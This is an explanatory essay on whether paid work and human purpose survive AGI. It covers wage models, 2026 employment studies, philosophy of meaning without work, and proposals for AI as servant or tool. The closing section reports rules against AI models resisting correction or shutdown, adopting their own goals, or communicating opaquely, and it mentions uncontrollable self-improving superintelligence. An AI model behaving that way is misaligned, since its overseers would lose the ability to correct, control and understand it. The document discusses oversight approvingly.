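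Smith's conclusion is more modest than his title. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible, not certain, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. One such limit might be the cost of building a chip factory, which has doubled about every four years. He also suggests laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such laws could protect wages, but partly by keeping compute scarce, so some of the drug design would never happen.

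### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model machines that master ever more complex tasks, and they also work out what would happen to wages if machines could do every task. They divide work into tiny mental tasks and prefer to measure a task's complexity by how much compute a machine needs to do it. In their model, wages depend mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. There may be one, because a brain can do only a finite amount of computation.

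| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain too complex for machines | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks soon, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then recover as capital builds up |

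The 5- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts growth at about 2% a year in its business-as-usual scenario. In its AGI scenarios the economy grows up to ten times as fast, so society as a whole gets much richer even though wages collapse.

The earlier example of a ten-task economy shows why wages might rise before they collapse. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and the wage is 1 when machines can't do any of the tasks. If machines take over five tasks, the wage rises to about 3.2, because their output makes the workers' remaining tasks much more valuable. If they take over nine, it falls to 1.1, because all the workers are left doing the same task. Once machines can do all ten, the wage is back to 1. A worker then adds as much as one more machine, and building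 more machines no longer raises the wage. In Korinek and Suh's model the fall is steeper, because tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

These results also bear on Zuckerberg's other argument, that people will invent new jobs. He points out that a generation ago there were no app developers or social media creators, and he expects one-person product studios and "personal biologists" to follow. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old mental tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering, for instance, means deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and trying again, and people could do all of these before language models existed. If machines can do every basic task, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it. This argument is convincing for the point when machines can do every basic task, but new jobs could employ people for a long time before then.

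Other assumptions change the results too. A shortage of something machines can't make, such as minerals, would worsen the outlook for wages. Automating research would improve it, because better technology raises what both workers and machines produce. Governments could also slow automation down, which in the AGI scenarios would benefit workers a lot, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output.

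### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace a person in any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of producing food and energy. He calls the rest supplementary, and his possible examples include hospitality, crafts and customer support.

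Restrepo shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for people. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply of energy couldn't keep up with everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to produce it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because compute has better uses.

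In the long run, a worker who does bottleneck work earns the value of the compute it would take to replace them. This applies the ledger calculation to the whole economy. Workers who do only supplementary work earn less than that, since otherwise employers would automate their jobs. In this model the value of extra compute settles at a constant level, so Smith is right that it doesn't fall to zero, but it doesn't rise without limit either.

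That constant could mean high or low pay. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If a chip that does 10¹⁵ rents for $2 an hour, matching a brain costs between $20 and $2,000 an hour. If chips became a hundred times cheaper, the range would be 20 cents to $20. Many jobs might also need much less computation than a brain does.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income tends to zero because compute keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't. This might take a while, since he estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. That capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. If it reached a hundred times humanity's combined brainpower, labour would receive at most about 1% of income.

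A tiny share of a huge economy could still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers' total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what people used to produce. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh because the two papers compare wages at different times. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In the ten-task economy, full automation returns the wage to its starting level of 1, which fits his result, but that is about two thirds below its peak. Thompson and colleagues similarly say that workers might not gain from going from today's partial automation to full automation.

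The zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials. Restrepo accepts that if these are scarce, people there would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and his guarantee about wages would not hold. He argues that the combined total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that might not help a tenant farmer, because all the extra income could go to the landlord.

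How wages change as automation advances depends on what limits it. If compute is scarce, companies automate a task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If algorithms are the constraint, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task and cut the pay of people who have no other task to move to. Amodei thinks AI may improve too fast for comparative advantage and other mechanisms to help workers as they have in the past. Thompson and colleagues, however, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

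### Work that buyers want from a person

Some customers care who does the work. A machine can already throw a baseball faster than any pitcher, but people still pay to watch the pitcher. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, because sport matters to people as a human struggle and achievement. A Catholic can receive absolution only from a priest. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

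Restrepo is sceptical about how far this preference goes. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. He also doubts that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it didn't come from a person. He is surely right about diagnosis, because parents mainly want the right answer. Therapy is less clear, because some people mainly want to feel better, while others want another person to understand them. An elderly man might happily let a robot lift him out of bed and still want to talk to a nurse over lunch.

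With these preferences, paid work could survive full automation with good wages, even if people bought most things from machines. Suppose workers receive 60% of income today, and AI then increases total income tenfold and takes over everything except services that buyers want from a person. If buyers spent 20% of their income on those services, and all of it went to wages, workers would earn more than three times as much in total as they do now. They would earn the same as now if buyers spent 6%, and a sixth as much if buyers spent 1%.

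The amount people spend on these services is only part of the answer, because some of them employ very few people. One footballer can entertain a hundred million viewers. Roughly 20,000 Americans make a living as professional athletes, while about four million work as home health and personal care aides. Care could employ far more people because a carer can keep only a few people company at once. It pays badly today, but wages could rise a lot if richer customers wanted more carers and would not accept machines instead.

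Having humans take responsibility for decisions probably wouldn't create many jobs. People may want a human judge to decide whether someone goes to prison, and the law may require an accountant to sign a company's accounts. But one accountant could sign ten thousand sets of accounts that AI prepared, unless the law also required her to check each one. Checking them would be a real job, but customers would have to pay for it whether or not they valued it.

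Human services also need customers with money. If nearly all income went to the owners of compute, workers' pay would depend on how much those owners wanted to spend on other people's time. A tax on the owners that funded a public income would give everyone else some money to spend, so neighbours could pay each other for childcare or music lessons. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Some demand for human work could remain without employing everyone, just as people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they once kept for work.

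### The labour market in 2026

AI can't yet do every task, so economists have looked for early effects in the jobs where it can do the most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

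The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's claim that people's abilities may be growing as fast as automation. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

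The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use Claude mainly to assist them. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, whose knowledge comes largely from textbooks, while helping experienced workers.

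Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. They found that employment of young workers had fallen by 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halved this to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' employment. But AI might also harm graduates in particular because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment would hide part of its effect.

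Young workers in jobs exposed to AI had also done unusually well early in the pandemic, so some of the later decline was a return to normal. The researchers estimate that the most exposed occupations have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the earlier boom. The payroll data also come from ADP's customers, who aren't typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a national survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero.

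### The case for blaming remote work

Other economists think remote work explains the shortage of entry-level jobs better than AI does. It is harder to train a beginner who is rarely in the same room. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

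The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, junior workers' share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask that also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

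Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. When they used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their estimate for young workers fell only from about 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect that the two teams disagree partly because one used payroll records and the other used online profiles and job advertisements.

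It is hard to tell who is right because the jobs most exposed to remote work also tend to be the most exposed to AI (the correlation is 0.77). The causes may also interact, since a company that has already turned a junior analyst's job into files and messages may find it easier to give that job to an AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* quotes a call for detailed data on how workplaces adopt AI, to separate the two effects. Such data would help, although companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

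Even conclusive evidence about young workers wouldn't show what happens to paid work when AI can do everything. In the ten-task economy, wages more than triple before they collapse, so strong employment in 2026 is compatible with paid work either lasting or ending. A real decline in entry-level hiring wouldn't prove that paid work is ending, since beginners might move into other occupations, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

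These studies also compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so they would show no effect if AI eventually reduced wages equally in every occupation. A more informative measure would be how much compute AI needs to do an hour of each kind of work, and what that compute costs. If that cost fell below the hourly wage a person needs to live on in one occupation after another, Smith's argument would still imply that people could find work, but they would need another source of income.

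## Whether people can live well without being needed

If machines did all the necessary work and everyone had a good income from some other source, people would still lose whatever else their jobs give them. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a Brookings paper, considers whether technology might hollow out people's sense of meaning as well as the labour market. But someone without a job can still be needed, like a father at home with a baby. It is much easier to imagine making up for the loss of a job than for no longer being needed by anyone.

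### What a job provides

| What a job provides | What it depends on | How people might get it without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Someone willing to pay | Public payments, or owning capital |
| Structure | Commitments that others notice if you break them | A team, a course, a choir |
| Skill | Effort at something difficult | A craft, a sport, an instrument |
| Status | What other people admire | Success in a group whose opinion matters to you |
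| Company | People who turn up regularly | Family, clubs, worship |
| Contribution | Others being better off because of you | Caring for someone who needs it |

None of these strictly requires paid work. Skill takes only effort, and a pianist can improve without an audience. Structure is harder to get alone, because people easily break promises to themselves. A woman who resolves to paint every morning can sleep in, but if she misses choir practice, someone will ask where she was. Status depends on convention. Where most adults have jobs, "What do you do?" means "What is your job?", but if nobody had a job, people would probably ask about something else.

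Contribution is the only good in the table that seems to require others to need your effort, and whether it does depends on what contribution means. It can mean making a difference, so that things would have gone worse without you, or doing your share of something people do together. If one of an orchestra's thirty violinists stays home, the audience may not hear any change, but the violinists who play are still doing their share. If machines did everything better, people might no longer make a difference, but they could still do their share in many activities like this.

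### Work as part of human dignity

In paragraphs 148 to 156 of *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presents work as part of human dignity. He holds that assistance cannot replace access to work, so a generous income for everyone would not be enough. This belongs to a Catholic tradition that goes back to Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891). John Paul II developed it in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), and the traditional argument goes roughly like this:

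1. When people work, they develop and express themselves as well as producing things.
2. Work gets its dignity from the person who does it, so a cleaner's work has as much dignity as a surgeon's.
3. People also support their families and take part in a common effort by working.
4. Money can replace a wage, but it can't replace these other goods.
5. So society should give people access to work, and treat financial help as a temporary measure where it can.

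The Church teaches that everyone, including a newborn or a man with severe dementia, has dignity simply by being human. In this view, work is a way of living out that dignity, so the argument doesn't imply that people who can't work lack it.

The weak point in this argument is the step from work to employment. John Paul II counted any human activity, manual or intellectual, as work, which would include raising children and studying. If these develop a person as well as a job does, a public income could give people more access to work in this sense by freeing them from jobs they dislike. Leo's defenders could reply that few people manage to organise such a life on their own, and the evidence on unemployment partly supports this.

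Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a review of the encyclical, objects that the encyclical treats work in "the categories of 1891 and 1981", such as unemployment and fair pay. Those categories suit an economy that needs workers and treats them badly. If employers needed nobody, governments could guarantee access to jobs only by creating them for the workers' own good.

It is unclear whether such jobs would provide what Leo values. In an experiment published in 2008, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Drazen Prelec paid students to assemble Lego figures, with the pay falling by 11 cents for each new figure. Students built 10.6 figures on average when the finished ones stayed on the desk, but only 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart in front of them. Both groups were paid at the same rates, and nobody needed the figures in either case. So people may tolerate useless work as long as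 nobody reminds them that it is useless. But an hour with Lego is very different from a career in a job that exists to keep you busy.

### The case for welcoming the end of work

Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people should welcome the end of work. He defines work narrowly, as activity done for economic reward, and accepts that many people love their work, but he objects to the system. Taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everyone depends on one, employers gain arbitrary power, insecure jobs spread, and work takes over people's evenings. For example, an employee who answers emails at midnight may win a promotion, but if all her colleagues do the same, they all lose sleep without gaining an advantage.

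Shorter hours and stronger rights might fix much of this without abolishing work. Danaher recognizes this, so he also argues that life without work would be better because people could pursue their own idea of a good life. But AI capable of ending work would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which many people find more meaningful than anything else they do. Danaher calls this a paradox. He once hoped people could enhance themselves to keep up, but now considers that too uncertain.

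Danaher proposes "withdrawal" instead. People would leave the world's important problems to machines and spend their lives on family, friends and games. He takes his idea of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits, for whom playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make her use a club. Danaher adds that a game serves no higher purpose, though the skills and friendships that come from it are real.

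Danaher's best argument is that people can do better craftwork when they don't need to earn money from it. A furniture maker who has to sell chairs may cut corners to keep the price down, while one who doesn't need the money can spend as long on a joint as it needs. Danaher also argues that idleness frees people from manipulation and from the demands of employers and clients. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, he worries that people now treat everything as a means to something else, such as a degree as a means to a job and the job as a means to a promotion.

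But practical demands can also improve a craft. A chair has to hold a person, and a surgeon learns from whether her patients live. Danaher follows Alasdair MacIntyre in saying that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so a footballer can be courageous just as a soldier can. The argument works for courage, but compassion needs someone who is suffering, and players pretending to suffer in a game wouldn't be a substitute.

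Danaher replies to such worries that people may even have a duty to leave some activities to machines. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and he thinks the same could become true of many other activities. This argument is persuasive where human involvement hurts somebody, but it gives a historian no reason to stop writing a book that an AI could have written better, because her book harms nobody.

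Amodei reaches a similar conclusion but is less hostile to work. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he writes that meaning comes "mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". He enjoys swimming and video games even though other people are better at them. He suggests that people who want accomplishment could spend years on a very difficult project, much as they now do research, found companies or try to become Hollywood actors. He doesn't think it would matter much that an AI could do it better.

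Amodei is right about swimming, but research and companies are awkward examples, because most researchers want to find out something nobody knows and most founders want customers. Having better machines around also differs from having better people around. A village doctor's patients need her, even though she isn't the best doctor in the world, because the best one is busy elsewhere. But a superior AI could be in every village. Gervet, in *Does meaning require authorship?*, credits Amodei with taking seriously the possibility that AI will drive most science and progress, and asks what role humanity would still play.

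Relationships are the more promising half of Amodei's answer. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an emerging consensus that relationships are what will be left once machines do everything else. She says that people who realize what this means will give "two cheers for the American work ethic". One reason to agree is that jobs give people a place in the world that doesn't depend on charm. If a shy man fixes boilers well, his customers are glad to see him. He might have a much harder time if people valued each other only as company.

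### Bostrom's defences against purposelessness

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that AI development has gone extremely well and asks what the point of human life would then be. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to do other things for themselves. In deep redundancy, those reasons disappear too. People don't need to exercise, for example, because tiny robots condition their muscles while they sleep, and they don't need to study French, because an AI can edit it into their brains.

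Bostrom considers shallow redundancy fairly easy to deal with. People would need what he calls a leisure culture, in which schools and communities teach them to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. Deep redundancy takes up most of the book. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, expects many readers to see deep redundancy as a low priority. Bostrom defends the topic by comparing extreme cases to a particle accelerator, because they separate values that ordinary life mixes together. This seems right, since almost everything people value today is also useful for something.

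He responds to deep redundancy with what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence":

1. **Pleasure.** People could feel far better than anyone does now. Bostrom thinks critics dismiss this too quickly because they imagine drug addicts instead of the best moments of their own lives.
2. **Experience texture.** The pleasure could come from appreciating beauty or understanding deep truths.
3. **Activity for its own sake.** People could do things as well as feel them, if some activities are valuable whatever they produce.
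4. **Artificial purpose.** People could set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine, like climbing Everest on foot when a helicopter is available.
5. **Sociocultural entanglement.** Other people could want something from you in particular.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats these as answers to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. The last defence matters most here because it is the only one in which anybody needs you. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom explains that if you care about what your friend wants, and she wants you to do something yourself, a machine can't do it for you. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was. Traditions can work the same way, since a family hasn't kept up a ritual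 if it sends robots to perform it.

Bostrom also suggests you could give a friend a purpose by deliberately making yourself want something from her. Astral Codex Ten criticizes this as gimmicky, and gives the example of someone pledging to be sad unless another person climbs Everest. The objection applies to invented wants but not to ordinary ones. A grandfather may love hearing his granddaughter play the cello. But if he asks her to play only so that she has something to do, he needs her no more than a parent baking a cake needs a three-year-old to stir, and she may feel foolish if she finds out.

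Bostrom adds that urgent problems may be hiding "quiet values". With no disease or poverty to fight, people might reasonably care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is plausible, though people who already have few urgent problems don't always take more interest in these values.

He then asks whether such a life would be meaningful. On a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, it would lack something important, because a meaningful life requires orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton thinks this shows that a highly meaningful life in utopia is possible on at least one plausible theory, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a lack of meaning.

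Cowen, in *human life in a post agi world talk*, expects that for the foreseeable future the stakes will be so high that people will instead struggle to cope with all the meaning in their lives. He says AI has already made him busier. That may be true for an economist who advises people about AI, but it is less obviously true for someone who has just lost a job to it.

### Games, experience machines and parents

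Suits himself had doubts about a life of games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagines a utopia where machines supply every good and people have already made every discovery. One character, Striver, is bored and builds houses that nobody needs. Another, Seeker, investigates scientific questions without looking up the answers. Suits argues that both are playing games, and that an ideal life would consist of playing games. But at the end, the Grasshopper fears that most people could not bear to know this and would persuade themselves that their houses and discoveries were useful.

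Chess is an encouraging case, because people still play it even though a phone can now beat the world champion. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in 2022. A few people have reacted differently. Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even the best human player would face an opponent nobody could defeat. He had wanted to be the best at Go, whereas most players only want to beat their friends or improve.

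However, nobody needed chess, so computers took away only the human claim to play it best. A nurse or a vaccine researcher replaced by AI would lose much more, because other people need their work. Blacksmithing is a closer comparison. Many people now do it for pleasure, though far fewer than once did it for a living.

The later defences add real activity to pleasure. Their climber on Everest really is climbing, while Nozick's experience machine would only simulate the climb. People's refusals to plug in are uncertain evidence against a life of pleasure, though. In a survey Felipe De Brigard published in 2010, students imagined learning that they were already in such a machine. When they were told nothing about the life outside, only about half said they would leave. Some people may therefore refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they know.

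Contact with reality also isn't enough for a good life. Chace, a writer on AI, describes Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs. He still isn't bored after carving hundreds of thousands of them, but his life is extremely boring. Peer is a craftsman, so Danaher needs to explain why a lifetime of games would be better. He could say that a good game keeps presenting new difficulties, while Peer would be satisfied even with nothing left to master.

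Parents are the hardest case. Suppose a machine could soothe a baby faster than her father, never lost its temper, and could teach her to read a year earlier. Bostrom allows that parenting might then become redundant. According to Chace, he also thinks parenting would fill too little of a very long life to give that life a purpose. If the father wanted only the best possible upbringing for his daughter, he should hand her over to the machine. But he probably also wants to bring her up himself, and she would probably rather have him read to her at bedtime, even if the machine read better.

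Because she wants him in particular, he has a role no machine can take over, but her wanting him depends on how much of her care he does himself. Babies become attached to the people who regularly look after them, so if the machine did nearly everything, she might come to want the machine. To stay needed, he would have to keep doing some things that the machine could do better. That seems fine for bedtime stories, but it would be wrong for measuring out medicine when she is seriously ill.

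### What happens to people without work

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their team studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when most families had nobody in work. People had more time to read, but library borrowing had fallen by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. A hidden observer watched people walk down the main street. About two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, while few of the women did, because they still had households to run.

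Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structured day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and regular activity. People could in principle get these elsewhere, but she thought no other modern institution provided them so reliably. But the evidence from Marienthal can't separate the effects of losing these things from the effects of losing money, and poverty may explain much of the misery. Families the researchers called "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while those they called "apathetic" had 19.

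Larger studies also find that unemployment is bad for mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 324 studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of people in work. The gap was larger in countries with weak unemployment protection, so money matters. Some people also lose their jobs because they are already unwell. But studies that follow the same people over time find that their mental health worsens when they lose a job and improves when they find one.

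The best evidence that work itself can improve well-being comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to paid survey work, the same amount of cash without work, or neither. The work improved their psychological well-being much more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This supports Leo's claim that assistance can't replace work. But the camp's residents had almost nothing else to do, and a rich society without jobs could offer people many other activities.

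A small amount of work may be enough to protect people's mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed more than 70,000 British residents between 2009 and 2018. People who moved into a job of up to eight hours a week had about a 30% lower risk of mental health problems, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. If the work caused the lower risk, sharing out the remaining jobs could protect many people during a long transition, though it wouldn't help once there were no jobs to share.

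Some of the harm of unemployment comes from living in a society that expects people to have jobs. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired, although their daily lives barely changed. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurts people less where more of those around them are also unemployed. Some of the harm also comes from being without company while others work. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim reported in 2014 that unemployed Americans' moods improve at weekends almost as much as workers' do, presumably because their friends and families are free. These findings suggest that being without work would hurt people less if nobody had to work than it hurts unemployed people today.

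Lottery winners avoid both poverty and stigma. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, and found that large prizes made people lastingly more satisfied with their lives. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But most winners keep working. A related Swedish study found that annual earnings fell by only about $1,100 for every $100,000 won. Winners also live among friends who still have jobs. Lotteries are therefore fairly weak evidence about life without work, though they are good evidence about wealth.

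OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 a month, which Altman helped to fund, has a similar limit. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so few had reason to build a life without work. They worked slightly less than the 2,000 people in the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. The trial shows that a modest income doesn't make people idle, as Danaher hopes. Recipients' stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

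### Aristocrats and retirees

People who have already lived without jobs are some evidence for Bostrom's optimism. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with Jane Austen. He seems perfectly content, and nobody says his life is fake. Hundreds of millions of retired people live somewhat like this on less money.

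The evidence on retirement is mixed but mostly not alarming. In 2018, Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov found that retiring made Americans more satisfied with their lives. They used pension eligibility ages to separate the effects of retirement from those of the poor health that often causes it. That year, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that American men's death rate jumps by about 2% at 62, when many claim Social Security and stop working. So retirement may harm some men even if most people enjoy it.

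Retirees are good evidence that people can live well without a job, but many of them are still needed. They look after grandchildren, nurse a husband or wife, and run charity shops. Most can also feel that they have done their share and earned their pension. Aristocrats often had duties too, as landlords, magistrates, army officers and members of parliament. Much of their status came from not having to work when nearly everyone else did, and that part of it would disappear if nobody worked.

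Still, some aristocrats did nothing useful and some retirees have nobody who depends on them, and it is implausible that all of them live badly. Their lives are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can flourish without being needed, but they are much weaker evidence that nearly everyone could. Retirees chose their friends and hobbies during decades when work gave them company, confidence and something to rest from. No study has followed people who grew up knowing that nobody would ever need them to do anything.

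## AI as servant, tool or partner of humanity

Whatever work is left for people, they also have to decide what their relationship with AI should be. A tool, such as a calculator, does nothing until someone uses it. A servant acts for someone else but settles the details, as a butler does when choosing the wine. A partner has aims of their own and can refuse to go along with yours. Most proposals for advanced AI mix these roles. They differ on how much an AI should do without instructions and whose judgment should prevail when it disagrees with a person.

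### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants humanist superintelligence to remain a servant however capable it becomes, and he puts avoiding harm first and faster progress second. The argument in Suleyman's essay of November 2025 goes roughly like this:

1. A general superintelligence would keep improving itself, so people would have to keep it under control forever.
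2. Every other developer in the world would have to do the same.
3. Nobody can yet explain how to guarantee this.
4. Systems that specialise in one field and have little autonomy are easier to control.
5. Such systems could still provide almost all the benefits.
6. So companies should build those systems instead.

The fourth and fifth premises are each plausible, but it is hard for one system to satisfy both. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so they would probably do better in a hospital. But MAI-DxO works by having a general language model play a panel of doctors, rather than using a model that knows only medicine. It got its best result with OpenAI's o3, which could also write software. Suleyman also wants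 everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers most of life.

He could reply that the limits should apply to a system's actions rather than its knowledge. A hospital might let an AI recommend a blood test but not order one. This is sensible, but then safety comes mostly from restricting autonomy, and specialisation adds little.

A subordinate AI could also leave people with less to do than Suleyman suggests, though he wants AI to "support and grow human roles, not take them away". A system that diagnosed illness far better than doctors would leave them little diagnosing to do, even if it obeyed every order.

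*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman accepts that developers of less safe systems might then move faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

### What Microsoft ranks above usefulness

In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft Code of Conduct that translates these aims into rules for its models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the Code comes first, followed by the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model) and then the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust a great deal, but they can't override two groups of rules. The Absolute Constraints forbid actions such as helping with biological weapons or mass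 surveillance. The Human Control Requirements forbid a model from resisting correction or shutdown, adopting goals on its own initiative, or continuing to work after its authorization expires.

If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. In one of Microsoft's tests, someone tells a model to stop in the middle of transferring files, and the model has to stop without undoing the transfers it has already made. This may leave half the files in each place, but tidying up would be a decision nobody asked the model to make.

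InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) ("Microsoft publishes a code for human oversight of AI models") reports that Microsoft's models must not communicate in ways people can't readily understand, either in their own reasoning or with other AI systems. Microsoft would give up any speed that agents could gain by using a language of their own, and it accepts that its models may have to be less general, autonomous or capable than they could be. The models should also discourage users from becoming too dependent on them or attached to them, and should refuse to make high-stakes personal decisions for users. Microsoft's idea of service therefore includes sometimes disobeying users to protect their independence.

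The order of authority also complicates the phrase "subordinate to humanity", because AI takes orders from particular people rather than from humanity as a whole. A nurse who uses her hospital's AI assistant has less authority over it than the hospital, which has less than Microsoft. Every company needs some rules that customers can't change, and a rule against helping with bioweapons protects everyone. But when the hospital and the nurse want different things, the model serves the hospital.

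So far the Code is evidence only of what Microsoft intends. The company hasn't trained its current models on it, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft also accepts that some organisations, in areas such as national security, may need capabilities that ordinary settings don't allow. It has asked the public whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to test. Whether a model's users are living well is much harder to check than whether the model shut down when told to.

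### AI that only answers

Anthony Aguirre and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio want AI to be less of a servant and more of a tool. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre takes "AGI" to mean "autonomous general intelligence". He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, because such a system could replace people instead of helping them. A tool AI could have high levels of one or two of these properties, but not all three. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it can't do anything else and doesn't make plans. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it can only drive.

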